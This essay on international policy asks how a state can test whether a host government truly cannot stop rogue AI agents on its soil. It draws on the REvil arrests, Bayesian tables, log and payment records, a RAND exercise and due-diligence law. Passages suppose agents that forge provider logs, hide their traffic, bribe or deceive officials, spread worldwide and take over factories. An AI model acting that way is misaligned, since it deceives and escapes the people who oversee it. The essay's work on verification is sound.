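Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Over a weekend in July 2021, REvil, a gang of Russian-speaking criminals, used it to disrupt about 1,500 businesses. President Biden telephoned President Putin the following Friday. DW's *US-Russia ties* (2021) reported that Biden then told reporters he expected Russia to act against such attacks from its soil "if we give them enough information to act on who that is". Biden was in effect publicly announcing a shared-location test.

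Six months later, on 14 January 2022, Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB) said it had arrested 14 members of REvil at the request of the United States. Krebs on Security (2022), a news site on computer crime, reported that the FSB had searched about two dozen addresses and seized large sums of cash and 20 expensive cars. Interfax's *FSB says it busted REvil cybergang at U.S. request* reported that the Americans had supplied information about the gang's leader, and that the FSB said it had then identified the group's "complete composition".

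The FSB identified a whole gang after the Americans gave it a tip about one man, so it was not short of investigators. It could probably have found a first lead by itself if anyone had told it to look, although Russia may not have known who was in the gang before the tip. Kevin Breen, a researcher at a security company, told Krebs on Security that Russian policy on cybercriminals had for years been "less than proactive to say the least".

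The timing also suggests that Russia's motives had changed more than its abilities. When it made the arrests, Russia had about 100,000 troops near Ukraine, and Biden was threatening severe sanctions if it invaded. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, called the arrests "Russian ransomware diplomacy", a signal that cooperation would continue if the United States did not impose the sanctions. This evidence would be stronger if the date when the Americans passed on the leader's details were public, because six months is not very long to investigate 14 people in several places.

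Russia also gave up less than it seemed to. Police from several countries had already hacked into REvil's operations and forced the gang offline. Only eight of the 14 suspects reached court, according to The Record's *Russia releases REvil members after convictions for payment card fraud* (2025). Four received sentences of up to six and a half years in October 2024. The following June, a court gave the others five years each but freed them immediately for time already served. Their convictions were for payment card fraud, not for REvil's best-known attacks.

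A coercer that accepted the arrests as proof of cooperation in January 2022 would have been disappointed by June 2025. A coercer dealing with AI agents should likewise check months later whether the servers that went offline are still offline and whether the same accounts are renting new ones.

### Offering to send engineers

If a host says its own staff cannot find the agents, the coercer can offer to send engineers. A host that turns down foreign police who offer to help catch a fugitive may be protecting him. It has a better excuse for turning down engineers, since anyone who searches a government data center for rogue agents will also see what else is on the machines, perhaps including tax files or weapons research.

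In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) examine how governments could check that others are following rules on large AI systems. They warn that such checks could expose sensitive information, and look for methods that protect models, data and code from theft. If governments that have agreed to inspections need this protection, a host state with no such agreement can reasonably hesitate to let inspectors in.

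The host's responses can greatly change the coercer's estimate of whether the host is unable to stop the agents or pretending. Suppose, for illustration, that the coercer starts with even odds between the two. It offers engineers, and the host refuses. It then names a server in a commercial data center, and a week later the server is still running.

| Evidence | Probability if unable | Probability if pretending | Likelihood ratio | Probability of inability so far |
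|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host refuses foreign engineers | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 43% |
| Host leaves the named server running | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.286 | 18% |

In the earlier example about a fugitive, an unable host refused help with probability 0.3, and a refusal lowered the probability of inability from 50 to 27 per cent by Bayes' rule. Here an unable host refuses with probability 0.6, so a refusal lowers the probability of inability only to 43 per cent. Failure to switch off the server is much stronger evidence against inability, since even a weak government can usually have one machine in a commercial building switched off.

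The two results may be linked, because a host that distrusts the coercer may both refuse its engineers and ignore its tips. If the refusal adds no evidence, the probability based on the server alone is about 22 per cent, so counting the refusal makes little difference.

If the server had been switched off, the coercer's conclusion would depend on how well it thinks a pretending host would understand the test. With the figures in the table, an unable host switches the server off with probability 0.8 and a pretending host with probability 0.3, so the estimated probability that the host is unable would rise from 43 to 67 per cent. But a pretending host that understands the test might comply with probability 0.75. The estimate would then rise only to 44 per cent, and the coercer should look at the unnamed servers on the same account.

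The coercer can also improve the offer. It could send software that the host's own engineers can read before running it, help to analyse a single seized machine that holds no government data, or pay for engineers from a country that both sides trust. Few honest hosts would refuse all of these. If the probability of refusing them all were 0.3 for a host that is unable to stop the agents and 0.8 for one that is pretending, a refusal would again lower the estimated probability that the host is unable to 27 per cent.

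Baker and colleagues note that inspectors in nuclear non-proliferation can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation. That is fair when a state has accepted inspections and negotiated limits on what the inspectors may see. A host that never agreed to inspections breaks no promise by refusing them. An honest host might also refuse in order to protect its secrets, so the coercer should treat refusal as evidence of dishonesty only to the extent that a dishonest host would be more likely to refuse.

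### Records that people do not leave

Bin Laden used couriers and avoided the telephone, so investigators had few records to check. AI agents leave many more, because somebody usually pays for the machines, electricity and network connections they use, or loses money on them. Different organisations keep records of each, often automatically.

| Record | Who holds it | What it could show | How someone could forge or defeat it |
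|---|---|---|---|
| Provider logs | The cloud company, which may be foreign | Which account started the agents, and when someone stopped them | The provider edits the logs on government orders, or agents with administrator control alter them |
| Payments | Banks, card companies and cryptocurrency exchanges | Who pays for the machines, and whether the payments stop when the host says the agents did | Agents or their protectors pay through front companies or stolen accounts |
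| Electricity use | The utility, which the host may own | Whether a site still draws power after its supposed shutdown | The utility changes the readings, or the site switches to generators |
| Network traffic | Network operators at both ends of a connection | Whether the machines still communicate with others abroad | Agents relay their traffic through other countries or make it resemble ordinary traffic |

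How easily a host can forge a record depends mostly on who holds it. If the host owns the electricity company, the company's readings are only as reliable as the host. A foreign bank or network operator is harder to influence, so the coercer should check the host's records against those held outside the host's reach. If the host's logs say a server stopped on Monday but a foreign network logged traffic from it on Thursday, at least one of the records is wrong.

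The host can make its logs more believable by giving outsiders a digital fingerprint of them each day. This is a short code that does not reveal what the logs contain but would change if anyone altered them. Investigators who later see the logs can recompute the code and check that nobody has rewritten them since. The check would not catch an entry that was false when it was made.

A false record does not prove that the government lied, because agents with administrator control, like those that broke into Hugging Face, could change the logs themselves. The host might then pass on the forged logs in good faith. Records from electricity meters and foreign networks are useful partly because agents inside one data center would have trouble altering those too.

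Fewer records are available without the host's help. Koopmanschap and Barten sort detection methods by the access they need. Anyone with a satellite can take images, but these miss small sites and agents on rented machines. Surveillance aircraft need access to the host's airspace, and electricity records need the utility's cooperation.

Better equipment may eventually help. Baker and colleagues describe devices that would intercept the data passing between AI chips, and sensors that would compare a data center's power use with the work its operator reports. An operator might defeat these checks with fake workloads that look genuine, and the researchers list detecting them as an unsolved problem. The methods are also meant for workloads that use thousands of chips for months, so they would miss an agent running on a few dozen.

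In the meantime, people can still be useful witnesses. Baker and colleagues think that whistleblower programmes and staff interviews need relatively little preparation, although their value depends on how many people know and how loyal they are. For example, a technician may be able to report that his manager told him to leave one row of machines alone. If the agents are running on hijacked home computers, though, there may be nobody to interview.

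### What the host might gain from the agents

A host has little reason to shelter agents that only cause damage. But agents could bring in money, for example by doing paid work online or stealing from foreigners, and could share it with officials who leave them alone. They might do research that the host's own scientists cannot. They could also attack the host's rivals while the government says it cannot control the agents.

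Only the last of these has a close precedent. The Record cites reports that Russia increasingly uses cybercriminals for espionage and hacking, and researchers who say these groups probably help the Kremlin deny its role in attacks linked to the war in Ukraine. It is unclear whether any REvil member did such work. Criminals can at least take instructions, but a government that tolerates AI agents because they attack others cannot be sure they will not attack its own ministries.

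The coercer can look at whom the agents harm. If they attack the host's rivals for months and never the host, that is some evidence of an arrangement, though the agents might also spare the host on their own to avoid provoking a government that could switch off their machines. Evidence that officials supply the agents with targets, computing power or warnings would be much stronger.

A financial motive is easier to check. The coercer can ask who owns the data center, how much the agents' account pays, and whether any of that money reaches officials. A host that earns a few thousand dollars a month in rent has little reason to risk sanctions to protect the agents, although an official who receives the money might.

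#### Officials whom the agents deceive or pay

A fugitive can bribe a policeman, and an agent may be able to do the same through an intermediary. The policeman may not know he is working for an agent, and may think that a foreign company is paying him to delay an inspection. An agent could also deceive honest officials, for instance by sending them a false technical report that a suspect server is clean. A minister might then tell foreigners, sincerely but wrongly, that there are no agents on it.

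A government with officials under the agents' influence is a version of the divided state, and the coercer should list it as a separate explanation before testing the host. Suppose that inability, pretense and agents' influence start out equally likely, and that a government under such influence refuses foreign engineers with probability 0.6 and leaves the named server running with probability 0.5. If the host does both, and the earlier figures still apply to the other two explanations, the probability of pretense is 57 per cent, down from 82 per cent when there were only two explanations. Agents' influence has a probability of 31 per cent and inability 12 per cent.

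The remedy also differs when the agents have deceived the host's leaders. Those leaders would want to know, so the coercer should show its evidence in person to someone senior who does not depend on the same technical staff. It can also name different servers to different agencies. If one agency's server is shut down and another's keeps running, the coercer has a better idea of which agency has the problem. A host that is pretending might stage this difference, but it would have to sacrifice a junior agency's reputation.

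### Whose agents they are

A government that claims it cannot stop rogue agents is also claiming that they are not its own. A state that wanted to attack its neighbours could launch agents itself and then say it had lost control of them, so the coercer has to consider that the host may be the attacker.

An exercise that RAND ran four times in 2025 shows how much depends on this judgment. Each run lasted two hours and had 11 to 14 participants, who played senior members of the US National Security Council. By RAND's count, 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

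The participants first learned of a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. After they discussed what to recommend to the president, the exercise moved forward a week. They then learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, were spreading through computer systems worldwide and had begun to take over factories.

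Before they knew the cause, participants wanted very different responses depending on whom they suspected:

- If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait.
- If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition that included China.
- If a rogue agent was responsible, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks and stop it from spreading.

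The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help. Participants therefore wanted better ways to trace an attack to its source and to tell an accident from a deliberate attack. They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of essential services. In all four runs they wanted international cooperation against the agents, and they suggested setting up a private channel to China beforehand.

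The exercise is evidence of what informed people would want to know, but not of which response would work. RAND also told its participants the answer after a week, while a real coercer might still be unsure a year later. Even so, the participants preferred steps that suit every explanation, and a coercer would be sensible to do the same when dealing with a host. For example, it can ask the host to isolate one data center before either side knows who launched the agents in it.

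Participants also observed that the US government would depend on the owners and operators of affected networks for information about the agents. A host that tells foreigners it is still waiting for a company's records may therefore be telling the truth, but it should be able to show when it asked for them.

### A duty to act on known harm

The coercer may be able to argue that the host has a legal duty to act. In its 1949 *Corfu Channel* judgment, the International Court of Justice said that a state must not knowingly let anyone use its territory for acts that violate another state's rights. Lawyers call the effort this requires "due diligence". In 2015, a UN group of government experts applied a similar idea to computer networks, but only as a voluntary norm.

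States still disagree about whether due diligence binds them in cyberspace. *Due diligence*, a collection of national positions from the NATO-linked cyber defence centre CCDCOE, lists Australia, France, Germany, Japan and eight other states as treating it as an obligation. The African Union agrees with them. Israel, New Zealand, Britain and Canada describe it as voluntary. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, says multilateral talks still mix voluntary expectations with binding rules.

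Even states that accept the duty attach conditions to it. The host must have known about the harmful activity or, on many accounts, should have known. New Zealand thinks only actual knowledge should count. Norway says a state is more likely to have been at fault for not knowing if the attackers used well-known, easily detected software. The African Union says control of a territory does not by itself prove knowledge of what happens there. Most of these governments say a state need not monitor everything on its networks.

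A precise warning from the coercer removes much of this uncertainty. It can test the host's claim that it cannot act, and it can also serve as legal notice. Once the host has the address of a server and evidence of what it is doing, it can no longer say it did not know about that machine. In Austria's view, for example, a state breaks its duty if it is aware of a criminal hacking group on its territory, receives a warning about an attack from there, and rejects the allegation without investigating. The Netherlands says it could ask another country to shut down servers used against it even if nobody had established that a state was behind the attack.

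The other condition is feasibility. States that accept the duty generally describe it as one of conduct, meaning a host must make a reasonable effort but need not succeed. Canada calls the norm voluntary, and it would not expect a state with limited technical means to respond to an attack it had failed to detect, but would expect a response once the state knew. Austria wants every state to build at least a minimum capacity, so a host that never built any could not keep using that as an excuse. Estonia lists accepting assistance among the possible measures, but it also says that a state's political capacity counts, which might help a government whose leaders fear the public reaction to a shutdown.

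These positions describe attacks by states and people, and the UN wording fits rogue agents badly. The norm concerns "internationally wrongful acts", a term that usually covers only breaches by states. *Due diligence in cyberspace* (Kastelic, 2021) points out that this wording limits what is expected of a host under the norm when the attacker is not a state. An agent that answers to nobody would raise the same difficulty. The older wording from *Corfu Channel* is easier to apply because it covers any acts contrary to another state's rights.

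Kastelic also notes that the norm seems to set the same expectations for a state where an attack starts and a state whose networks only carry it, although the transit state may be much less able to stop it. When agents relay their traffic through several countries, the coercer should establish whether a state is the origin or only a transit point before accusing it of sheltering them.

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue for a much wider duty to regulate AI before it can cause a catastrophe. They base this duty on the right to life and on the principle that scientific uncertainty does not justify waiting. If governments accepted it, a host state could be at fault for having no way to stop agents, even if it did everything possible once they appeared.

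A breach of due diligence would not automatically permit an attack. France regards the duty as binding, but says a host's failure or inability to stop a cyberattack from its territory does not justify using force against it. It explicitly rejects the unwilling-or-unable test for cyberattacks by non-state groups. It would allow diplomatic measures, a referral to the UN Security Council, or countermeasures, which are normally unlawful steps that a state may take in response to another's breach.
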